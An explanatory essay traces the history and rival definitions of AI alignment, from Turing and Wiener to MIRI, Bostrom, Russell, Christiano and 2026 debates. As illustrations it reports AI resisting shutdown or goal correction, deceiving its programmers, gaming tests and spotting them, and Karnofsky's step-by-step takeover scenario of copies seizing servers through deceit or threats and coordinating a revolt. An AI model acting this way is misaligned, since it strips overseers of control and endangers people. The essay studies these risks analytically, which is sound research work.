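# The original alignment problem: making a superhuman AI serve humanity's interests without harming people incidentally

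## The problem in outline and where it came from

The original AI alignment problem is how to make an AI system that is more capable than people serve human interests. The researchers who first posed it mainly feared that a machine with no hatred of people might destroy them while pursuing an unrelated goal, as humans have destroyed other species while clearing land. Such a system has to avoid harming people as a by-product of its work, and it also has to do them good. Since 2014 the usual name for this problem has been "alignment", a word that many researchers now also apply to more ordinary questions, such as whether a chatbot follows its instructions.

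### Goals, superhuman systems and one example

A "goal" in this literature implies no feelings or desires. A system's goal is whatever its choices tend to bring about. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense: if the opponent plays differently, the program's replies change too, and they keep leading back towards checkmate. Theorists often write a goal as a function U that gives each possible outcome a score. A system that pursued its goal perfectly would then take the action *a* with the highest expected score:

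expected score of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a*. Real systems at best approximate this. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, point out that humans do not obviously maximise any such function, so general intelligence does not require it.

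Most writers take their definition of "superhuman" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are worse than individuals at many tasks and too loosely organised to count as one intellect.

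The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early example of how such a system could kill people without being hostile to them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he imagined a sceptic describing an AI whose task is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

Some invented figures illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a system picks the plan with the highest expected score U, where U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It has a 60% chance of success with the computers it already runs on, and a 95% chance if it covers the continents with new ones. The expected scores are 0.60 and 0.95, so the system builds. The loss of land and electricity, and the waste heat, kill the people who live there, but their deaths don't affect either score. If sparing a few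 habitable regions lowered the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, that plan would score 0.949, and the system would take those regions as well. An engineer who might switch the machine off halfway also lowers the expected score, so a plan that keeps the engineer away from the switch scores higher.

Yudkowsky's reply to the sceptic was hopeful. He wrote that the story horrifies an audience because everyone in the room, including the sceptic, can already tell that this is unfriendly behaviour. People make such judgements with some machinery in their heads, and if programmers could build an AI that fully understood that machinery, they might not have to compromise on its design. The reply addresses the AI's knowledge better than its motivation, because in the sum above, a system could predict every objection people would raise and still give all of them a score of zero.

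### From Turing to *Superintelligence*

In 1951, Alan Turing raised the possibility that people would lose control of thinking machines. He said in one talk that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so people should expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. In another talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that the species would still feel "greatly humbled". It is not clear how literally he meant the first remark. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's vision of intelligent machines, treats it as irony at the expense of intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Turing did not discuss in either passage what the machines would be trying to achieve, which is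 the starting point of the alignment problem.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took up that question nine years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Speed troubled him most. People can in principle understand and criticise anything a machine does, but they may finish doing so long after it has acted, and so not know in time when to turn it off. He also cited old stories about magic that grants wishes literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice who nearly drowns because his broom keeps fetching water. Similarly, a bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with bottles that can't be sold. A machine that learns strategy from war games, under rules for victory that differ from what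 the country wants, may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once the machine is running, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

Wiener's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. He expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time. A machine can do damage whenever its purpose is wrong and people can't intervene, and greater capability makes the damage larger and intervention harder.

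The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, extended the problem to superhuman machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, leading to either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is close to a one-line statement of the alignment problem. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more optimistic and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not work on how to meet that condition in the paper.

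For the next three decades, the problem remained a subject for futurists and novelists. According to Burden et al., sustained work began around 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute at first intended to build a superintelligent AI itself and only later turned to the dangers. Yudkowsky's early term for the aim was "Friendly AI", which he defined as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He also ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, reasoning that it would fail once the AI improved. He has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete, but that restriction still shapes how MIRI and others judge proposals.

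Bostrom gave the field its standard illustration, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then ever larger parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might have no rival. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference, and even one confined to a text terminal might talk its handlers into releasing it. He proposed giving a superintelligence a philanthropic top goal. A system that starts with such a goal has reason to keep it, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. The paperclip maker would resist correction for the same reason. Like Good in 1965, Bostrom concluded in 2003 that people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care, because it would help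 with other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the most quoted sentence in this literature in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but your body consists of atoms "which it can use for something else". The chapter is more specific than the earlier work about how this could happen. It describes an AI that thinks far faster than people and obtains molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange all the matter within reach to suit its goal, and people would survive only if the goal took specific account of them.

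Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas and brought them to a wide audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk were among those who praised it. The book rests on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom built on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as gaining resources and preserving themselves. This is meant to apply even when the final goal is modest. Burden et al. retell the example of a system told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. Because it can never be quite certain of its count, it has a reason to keep counting and to turn more and more of the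 planet into counting equipment.

### The name

The problem came to be called "alignment" in the same year, though the term's exact origin is unclear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote of "the value alignment problem" in an essay of November 2014. MIRI's staff were then drafting a research agenda, and their drafts still used "Friendly AI" in late October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda on 23 December.

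Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested the term to the institute that year, before anyone used it in public. He says MIRI dropped the word "value" so that readers would not think the whole problem was teaching a machine what to value, which is only one part of it. Russell said at an event that he had not coined the name. Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in 2002, though few people cited them. Usage took time to settle, and Yudkowsky (2015) still titled an essay on the subject *The Value Loading Problem*.

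### The argument in four premises

The December 2014 agenda applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. It also contained a very short version of the case for worry. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, argued that intelligence is what gave humans their power over the environment, and that a superintelligent system could gain extraordinary power in the same way. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default the system would have an incentive to take resources that people now use. Could it not share? They thought it unlikely, since there is no reason to expect an artificial agent to have human motives such as fairness or compassion. Written out in full, the argument runs:

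- (P1) A system more capable than humanity can get its way against human resistance.
- (P2) Such a system may have a goal that gives human welfare no weight.
- (P3) For most such goals, more resources and less interference are useful.
- (P4) Taking resources and removing interference on a large scale destroys what people need to live, and nothing else restrains the system.
- (C) People then die, although nothing wished them harm.

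Because of the "may" in P2, the argument shows only that an indifferent superintelligence, and therefore the catastrophe, is possible. A forecast requires an estimate of how often the actual methods of building AI would produce an indifferent system, which the orthogonality thesis does not provide. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) goes further, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. That is a claim about engineering, and it could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

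P1 also goes beyond Bostrom's definition, which compares a machine with the best individual humans. P1 compares it with eight billion people who have governments, armies and computers of their own. To get from the definition to P1, Bostrom also assumed that the machine could copy itself very easily and improve its own design, and that it might pass from roughly human level to far beyond it in days. Someone who expects slower progress, or many rival systems of similar strength, can accept the definition but reject P1.

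P4 assumes the most of the four. Its last clause rules out both other AI systems that would protect people and any concern for people, however slight, in the system's own goal. Even a very small weight on human survival might be enough for the system to spare people if it gave up very little by doing so, so much of the dispute is about how much it would have to give up.

Some critics accept large parts of the argument. In 2016 Yudkowsky listed the claims behind the worry and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about the danger, which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice".

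### Who holds the worry now

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who according to MIRI were the three most cited living scientists in the field. MIRI's own researchers go further and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques. Hinton has put the chance at 10% within 20 years, and in April 2024 at more than 50%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% for the next decade (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, 2026). He was speaking just after Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of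 "gambling with our lives". All these percentages are personal judgements, and they cover every way AI might kill everyone, including deliberate misuse, so none is an estimate for the four-premise argument alone. President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, dismissed the warnings. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the technology journalist Carl Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with equally powerful AIs that are on their side. The first argument contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and the second contradicts P1. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to harm other people.

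## What "aligned" was defined to mean

In 2014, MIRI defined an aligned system as one that is smarter than people and "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The later edition of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), keeps this definition unchanged. MIRI chose that title in 2016 to distinguish the paper from a second agenda, on machine learning. Under MIRI's definition, a translation program is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it isn't smarter than people. The definition also has two separate requirements, reliability and beneficial goals, since a system can pursue a terrible goal reliably or a good one badly.

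### The three challenges of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes.

Most of the agenda concerns reliability, which is separate from whether the goal is good, so a machine that reliably made paperclips would meet the standard. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the difficulty with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The search could not have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features its makers thought relevant. A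 superintelligence would find many more such tricks, so Soares and Fallenstein did not think that even extensive testing could justify trusting one. They wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why it solves it. Chess programmers had both after Claude Shannon described the game in 1950 as a search through a tree of possible moves, but nobody had an equivalent for general intelligence.

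Even a goal as simple as making diamond is hard to specify formally. Diamond can be described exactly as an arrangement of carbon atoms, but the system may not model the world in terms of atoms, in which case something has to identify the carbon in its model. "Flourishing humans", another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, has no such exact description. Programmers could instead reward the system for what its sensors report, but an agent good at earning that reward is likely to seize control of the sensors. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the system would have to learn what to value.

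A system that had beneficial goals from the start would count as aligned even if nobody could ever change it, so the definition does not require cooperation. Cooperation matters because the programmers are more likely to get the goals wrong, and a system with the wrong goals has an incentive to deceive them and resist correction.

In a footnote, the two authors wrote that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests", since they did not want to benefit people at the expense of sentient animals, or of sentient machines if anyone builds them. The text that MIRI announced in 2014 refers to a positive impact "on humanity", which the later edition changes to "on the world".

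### Four other definitions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the problem "the control problem" and described it as a principal-agent problem, the economic term for what arises when one party acts on behalf of another whose interests differ. A summary of his chapter published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses and negotiate a price. The person hired wants the fee, won't have to live in the house, and can lie about how many houses they saw. An AI project has one such problem between its sponsors and its engineers, which ordinary management can deal with. The control problem is a second one, between the project and the superintelligence. The project has to make sure that the system does not harm the project's interests, which need not be humanity's. Any method counts, including sealing the system off from the world or limiting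 its abilities, so a project could in principle solve the control problem with a system whose goals are bad.

In a short essay published on the website Edge in January 2015, Stuart Russell complained that his fellow AI researchers had become very good at maximising a utility function but treated the choice of function as someone else's responsibility. He wanted machines to learn the function from people. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning should learn that the owner wants coffee in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell's eventual aim was intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He thought the work would matter for self-driving cars as well as for machines that could cause human extinction.

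Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Russell's idea into mathematics (Russell was one of them). They described alignment as a game between a human and a robot, who at each step receive the same reward:

R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*_H and *a*_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human values. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to work it out to do well. Finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a known type of planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. The paper also proves that the human should not act as they would alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible may teach the robot less than someone who goes out of their way to demonstrate.

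Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, used the word far more broadly, for the whole subject of developing advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Both "advanced" and "good" were placeholders for ideas still under debate. The subject included Russell's value alignment as its main subproblem, as well as forecasts of how fast an AI might gain abilities. Yudkowsky compared alignment to pointing a rocket. He disliked the term "control problem" because it suggests forcing a rocket back on course after it has been pointed the wrong way. He disliked "AI safety" because it suggests that safety is an add-on, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

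In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who had earlier written about "AI control", called an AI A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is intent alignment, and it concerns only motives. If A goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. More knowledge would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano left out the problem of getting such facts right because he thought it less urgent and expected it to need different techniques. He also called his definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what it means for a machine to try. Its motives can't simply be inferred from the objective it was trained on, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and most people aren't trying to have as many children as possible.

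### Four cases that separate the definitions

Four hypothetical systems help compare the definitions. All are highly capable unless the case itself rules that out. The first helps its operator poison a city, exactly as instructed. The second sincerely tries to help but makes a disastrous mistake. The third never does anything harmful or useful. The fourth shuts down every cigarette factory despite protests from smokers and its own makers, and people live longer and better lives as a result. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from each definition's wording, because nobody who proposed a definition ruled on all four cases.

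| Definition | Obeys a murderous operator | Means well but errs | Safe but useless | Benefits people against their stated wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 agenda | Not aligned | Not aligned if serious errors are likely | Not aligned | Aligned, but fails the cooperation challenge |
| Control problem | Solved, if the operator runs the project | Not solved, if the error harms the project | Solved, if avoiding harm is enough | Depends on whether the project's interests include obedience |
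| Value alignment | Aligned with the operator's values, not with humanity's | Can be aligned, if it is still learning | Not aligned | Aligned, if people value health above smoking |
| Yudkowsky's broad usage | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned | Aligned, if the outcome is good overall |
| Intent alignment | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned only if it is trying and failing | Depends on what "wants" means |

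The definitions differ most in the case of the murderous operator. Christiano's definition requires naming an operator, while the 2014 definition doesn't. Intent alignment is a cleaner engineering target as a result, since nobody has to settle what is good before working on it. But a complete solution could leave most people worse off if the wrong person gives the orders. The operator has to be named even for ordinary chatbots. A chatbot that refuses to give a user a recipe for poison goes against the user's wishes but follows those of the company that trained it.

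Christiano explicitly allows that an aligned assistant can make serious mistakes while meaning well. It might overlook a terrible side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, so people could die through the actions of a system that was aligned with its operator throughout. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to exclude this, so their notion of reliability includes reasoning well in situations the programmers never imagined.

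Yudkowsky discussed harmless but useless systems in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that if all you need is an object that does nothing dangerous, you could try a sponge. He objected that a harmless system that can't do anything important leaves some other developer free to build a deadly one a few months later. Bostrom's position is less clear. He first describes the aim as a superintelligence that would realise its sponsor's goals, which rules out a useless system, but then defines the control problem as avoiding harm to the project, which a useless system would do. He also remarked that a perfectly isolated superintelligence would be of little use to anyone.

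The cigarette case is hardest for the definitions that refer to what people want or value. Christiano discussed a similar case, in which he gives an AI an indirect definition of his long-term values and it pursues them effectively. The AI would probably take power away from him for a while, to expand faster and keep him safer. He was willing to call this system aligned, but not "corrigible", the field's term for a system that lets people correct it. So an intent-aligned system may overrule H if "what H wants" covers long-term values, but not if it covers only present wishes. Christiano admitted that this phrase was even more problematic than "trying". Russell's view also leaves room for overruling people, because he regards them as inconsistent and weak-willed, and a machine that learned only from their statements would miss much of what they value. But he also wanted machines to hold long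 conversations with people before doing anything serious, which the cigarette system did not do. None of these definitions solves the separate problem of whose interests should count and who decides.

### Did the word once mean "AI does not kill everyone"?

Some people in the field complain that "alignment" used to mean stopping AI from killing everyone, and that AI companies diluted the term to include making chatbots polite. One half-joking proposal was to give up the word and call the original aim "AI notkilleveryoneism".

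Christiano answered that the word had never meant only survival. Russell was talking about matching a machine's utility function to the values of the human race. The 2014 agenda required beneficial goals, and Bostrom required a system that doesn't harm its project's interests. All of these are broader than survival. Christiano had adopted the word in 2017 at the suggestion of MIRI staff, who offered it as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. He called Yudkowsky's usage a terrible definition because almost any work might qualify. For example, making an AI better at politics, so that it doesn't start a war by accident, would count as alignment. He argued that people who define a field as whatever makes AI turn out well can't object when others describe their own work as part of it.

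One critic replied that Bostrom's wording is narrower in context, because his chapter opens with existential catastrophe as the default outcome, so he did not have harms such as gender bias in mind. But on reflection the critic conceded that "alignment" had never referred exclusively to extinction, though most discussion of it in their community had. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a long-time researcher on extinction risk, goes somewhat further and says the term was invented for "the hard technical problem of AI existential safety", meaning how to build an AI that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. People at MIRI also defend the broad usage. They think a word for good outcomes keeps researchers' attention on what ultimately matters, and they now distinguish "outcome alignment" from "intent alignment" where confusion is likely.

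The documents support Christiano on the definitions. Russell's essay mentions both household robots and the end of the species, and "beneficial" means much more than leaving survivors. *AGI Ruin*, published eight years after the agenda, comes closest to the supposed original meaning. Yudkowsky wrote there that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could also do something large enough to stop others from building a deadly AI. Even there, he was describing where the difficulty lies. He thought that anyone who got the risk of killing everyone well below certainty could reduce it much further with only slightly more effort.

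The critics have a better case about motive, since fear of catastrophe runs through all the early texts. They are also right that something changed, though the systems changed more than the standard did. In 2014 MIRI defined "aligned" for machines that did not exist. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* dates the shift to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could do many of the things ChatGPT later did but did not follow instructions, because it had only been trained to predict the next piece of text. A user who wanted "apple" in French had to type a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. Alignment techniques turned such models into usable products, and alignment went from an obscure worry to a central part of AI engineering. The essay argues that "getting the model to want to do what we want" then became "getting the model to do what we want". A model can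 fail at the second simply because it lacks the ability.

### The word in 2026

The new meaning is now close to official. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the definitions in use are not all compatible, and reports that much current research defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". It explains that researchers study behaviour because they still don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. That is sensible, but the 2014 problem was about goals, and a capable system with the wrong goals may behave as intended while it has reason to.

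*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a still wider sense, in which researchers call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. They count work on making image captions accurate and on reducing the false statements that language models make up as alignment work. Alignment in this sense is hard to distinguish from competence, so a system that became better at everything, including things its makers would dread, could count as better aligned. The paper suggests that the rival camps disagree less about which properties a system should have than about which systems they mean.

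Other recent work returns to parts of the older problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls the prevention of harm "negative alignment" and credits it with raising the rate at which models reject harmful requests from almost zero to more than 97%. It then argues for systems that support human flourishing, with intent alignment as a necessary first step. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) revives the principal-agent framework that Bostrom used, but is about a class of problems in institutions rather than one project with one superintelligence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) doubts that anyone can guarantee a system's alignment once it operates in open-ended conditions, and adds that aligned systems would not by themselves make a society safe. This last objection also applies to intent alignment, as the example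 of the murderous operator shows.

AI companies regularly describe their models as aligned. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, this means that a model appears to its developers to be aligned, but they have no convincing proof. The essay calls getting that proof "the assurance problem" and suggests that this may be much harder than alignment itself, because developers shape a model by trial and error and can't easily find out what its goals are. Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated this problem, writing next to their definition that a system which "merely seems to meet the challenges" would not be enough to justify confidence.

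## What changes when a system is more capable than people

The 2014 definition of "aligned" covers only systems that are smarter than people. Under the argument's first premise (P1), such a system can get its way even if people resist. "Smarter than people" can mean at least three things, and P1 follows from only one of them.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A system can be superhuman in one field. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives two examples from Google DeepMind. Ke Jie, one of the greatest Go players ever, called the program AlphaGo Master a "God of Go", and AlphaChip lays out computer chips in hours, while engineers need weeks or months. A system can also be superhuman in most fields, which is roughly Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Nielsen also requires that the system be able to act in the physical world, and MIRI includes military ability. Finally, a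 system can be stronger than humanity acting together.

P1 requires the last of these, because individual brilliance is not enough. Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. P1 also doesn't strictly require superiority in most fields. A system that was mediocre at poetry and geology, but exceptional at breaking into computers and persuading people, might be able to take over.

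Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could overpower people. In the first, a single AI might be able to take over alone. In the second, a group of AIs might be able to take over if they coordinated, and be in a position to do so. In the other two, many AIs might each seek power separately, and people might be unable to recover. These two differ in whether this happens over a short or a long period, because a longer one gives people more time to notice and correct each attempt. Carlsmith thinks the world can and should avoid the single-AI case by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist that AI. But resisting a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI whose work nobody understands may require another AI. Protecting against one system could therefore create a group of AIs that would be able to take over if they coordinated.

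### Faults that nobody can repair afterwards

Programmers mostly deal with faults by trial and error. A program misbehaves, someone notices, and the next version is better. This works as long as people can see what went wrong and can still change the program.

People have limited foresight even about weak systems. The evolved circuit that turned itself into a radio surprised its makers, even though it came from a blind search. Soares and Fallenstein also cite Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. Poe reasoned that Babbage's calculating machine was possible because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess neither player's next move is forced. He reasoned carefully but lacked one idea, which was to search through a tree of possible moves. Anyone who lists what a superhuman system could not do may be making the same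 mistake.

Checking the work gets harder too. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that they judge to be good. If the model takes thousands of steps in a field they don't understand, they may unknowingly reward it for lying or cheating. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), cautions that flawed rewards might produce an AI that sometimes lies and cheats, but that such an AI would not necessarily try to take over the world if it got the chance. The difficulty of checking varies by field. Software can check a formal proof line by line, no matter how capable the system that wrote it, but nothing comparable exists for a business strategy.

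The most important situation to test is one in which the system could take over if it tried, but a test that makes takeover possible also risks causing it. Developers therefore have to train and test systems where failure is harmless and rely on good behaviour carrying over, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Harmless situations become scarcer as systems improve, because even talking to a sufficiently persuasive AI is dangerous. A fake opportunity to take over only works as a test if the system mistakes it for a real one, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that leading models can often detect when they are being tested.

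It isn't always hard to predict how something will go in a situation that hasn't been tried. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had it, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. He thinks AI is harder mainly because developers can't read the system's reasoning from its internal workings, and because it may be behaving well in order to pass their tests.

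Yudkowsky's main concern is what happens after a mistake. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he describes the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including any that might have fixed the problem. People rely on off switches and retraining to correct an AI, so they can't correct a fault that affects those mechanisms. His second example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. NASA knew the physics and had experience of earlier probes,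 but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months.

Critics accept that one attempt may be decisive but disagree with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn beforehand. In the discussion of his essay, one reader quotes Paul Christiano, who expects a lot of useful feedback from earlier experiments, and Sam Marks, who thinks AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this and that the issue is whether people will learn enough.

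In a similar exchange under MIRI's essay, a defender of the essay compared developers to people raising a baby dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, what they learn from the baby has to hold for an adult that can burn the city down. A critic answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a difference between test and use isn't enough to predict failure. The critic said someone has to explain why the ability to take over would make good behaviour break down. The defender replied that if two dozen things change between the two situations, and people notice twelve of them early and foresee six of the others, the remaining six will still surprise them.

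The danger depends on how likely each surprise is to be fatal. If there are six independent surprises and each has a 30% chance of being fatal, humanity survives with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If each has a 5% chance, the probability of survival is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The 30% and 5% figures are invented, and neither side has evidence that would settle which is closer to the truth.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests proceeding in small steps, in which AIs of roughly human ability could align slightly smarter successors, which would align the next generation, and so on. Developers might run 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, producing 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated part of this plan and objected to it. They were happy to leave computer vision to a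 machine, but they thought no problem was safe to delegate to a highly intelligent system with incentives to deceive its programmers, least of all the problem of making AI tolerant of its makers' errors. The plan therefore needs the first AIs doing this research to be honest, though people would be checking this in systems not much smarter than themselves.

### How AIs of human ability could defeat humanity

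P1 might hold even if no AI ever became smarter than the best people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in 2022, and it rests on numbers. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained one can immediately run a great many copies:

number of copies = computing used for training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year

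Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Using cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions of them.

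The AIs would begin on servers that people can unplug, so they would first need to get control of servers without that weakness. Karnofsky suggested that they might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or use a company's machines while making them appear to do their normal work. From such a base they could make money, recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computer systems. Meanwhile, most AIs would behave well until they saw a chance for a rebellion to succeed. He also expected companies and governments to have put AIs in charge of many robots and weapons by then, for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

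Karnofsky was asking whether AIs could overthrow humanity, so he assumed that they wanted to and worked together. Assuming that they work together is a large step, because several hundred million AIs that don't coordinate would not act as a single force. Carlsmith suggests denying AIs any private means of communication. He thinks this might be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but is more doubtful about highly superintelligent ones. Even without a prior agreement, AIs might join a revolt that one of them had started if they expected it to succeed.

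A system more capable than people may be hard to switch off. Rendall and colleagues say that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Nielsen argues that society could not easily switch off Facebook either, even if it did more harm than good, because too many people and powerful interests depend on it.

### The objection that intelligence is not power

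The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and use capability and power instead. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, which a very capable system may lack. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

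They also expect AI to change the world slowly. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies need longer to turn it into products, and institutions need longer still to adopt those. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the internet, which took decades to become the medium for most knowledge work and has had small effects on productivity. Other sceptics, cited by Rendall and colleagues, note that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

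Capability and power are worth distinguishing, but capability can be a means of getting power, and Karnofsky's scenario describes one way. People also hand over power voluntarily. Nielsen mentions the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were killed. Slow adoption would help against a takeover by AIs that already run the factories and the army, but it would help less against one that began with hacking or persuasion, which don't require AI to be widely adopted first.

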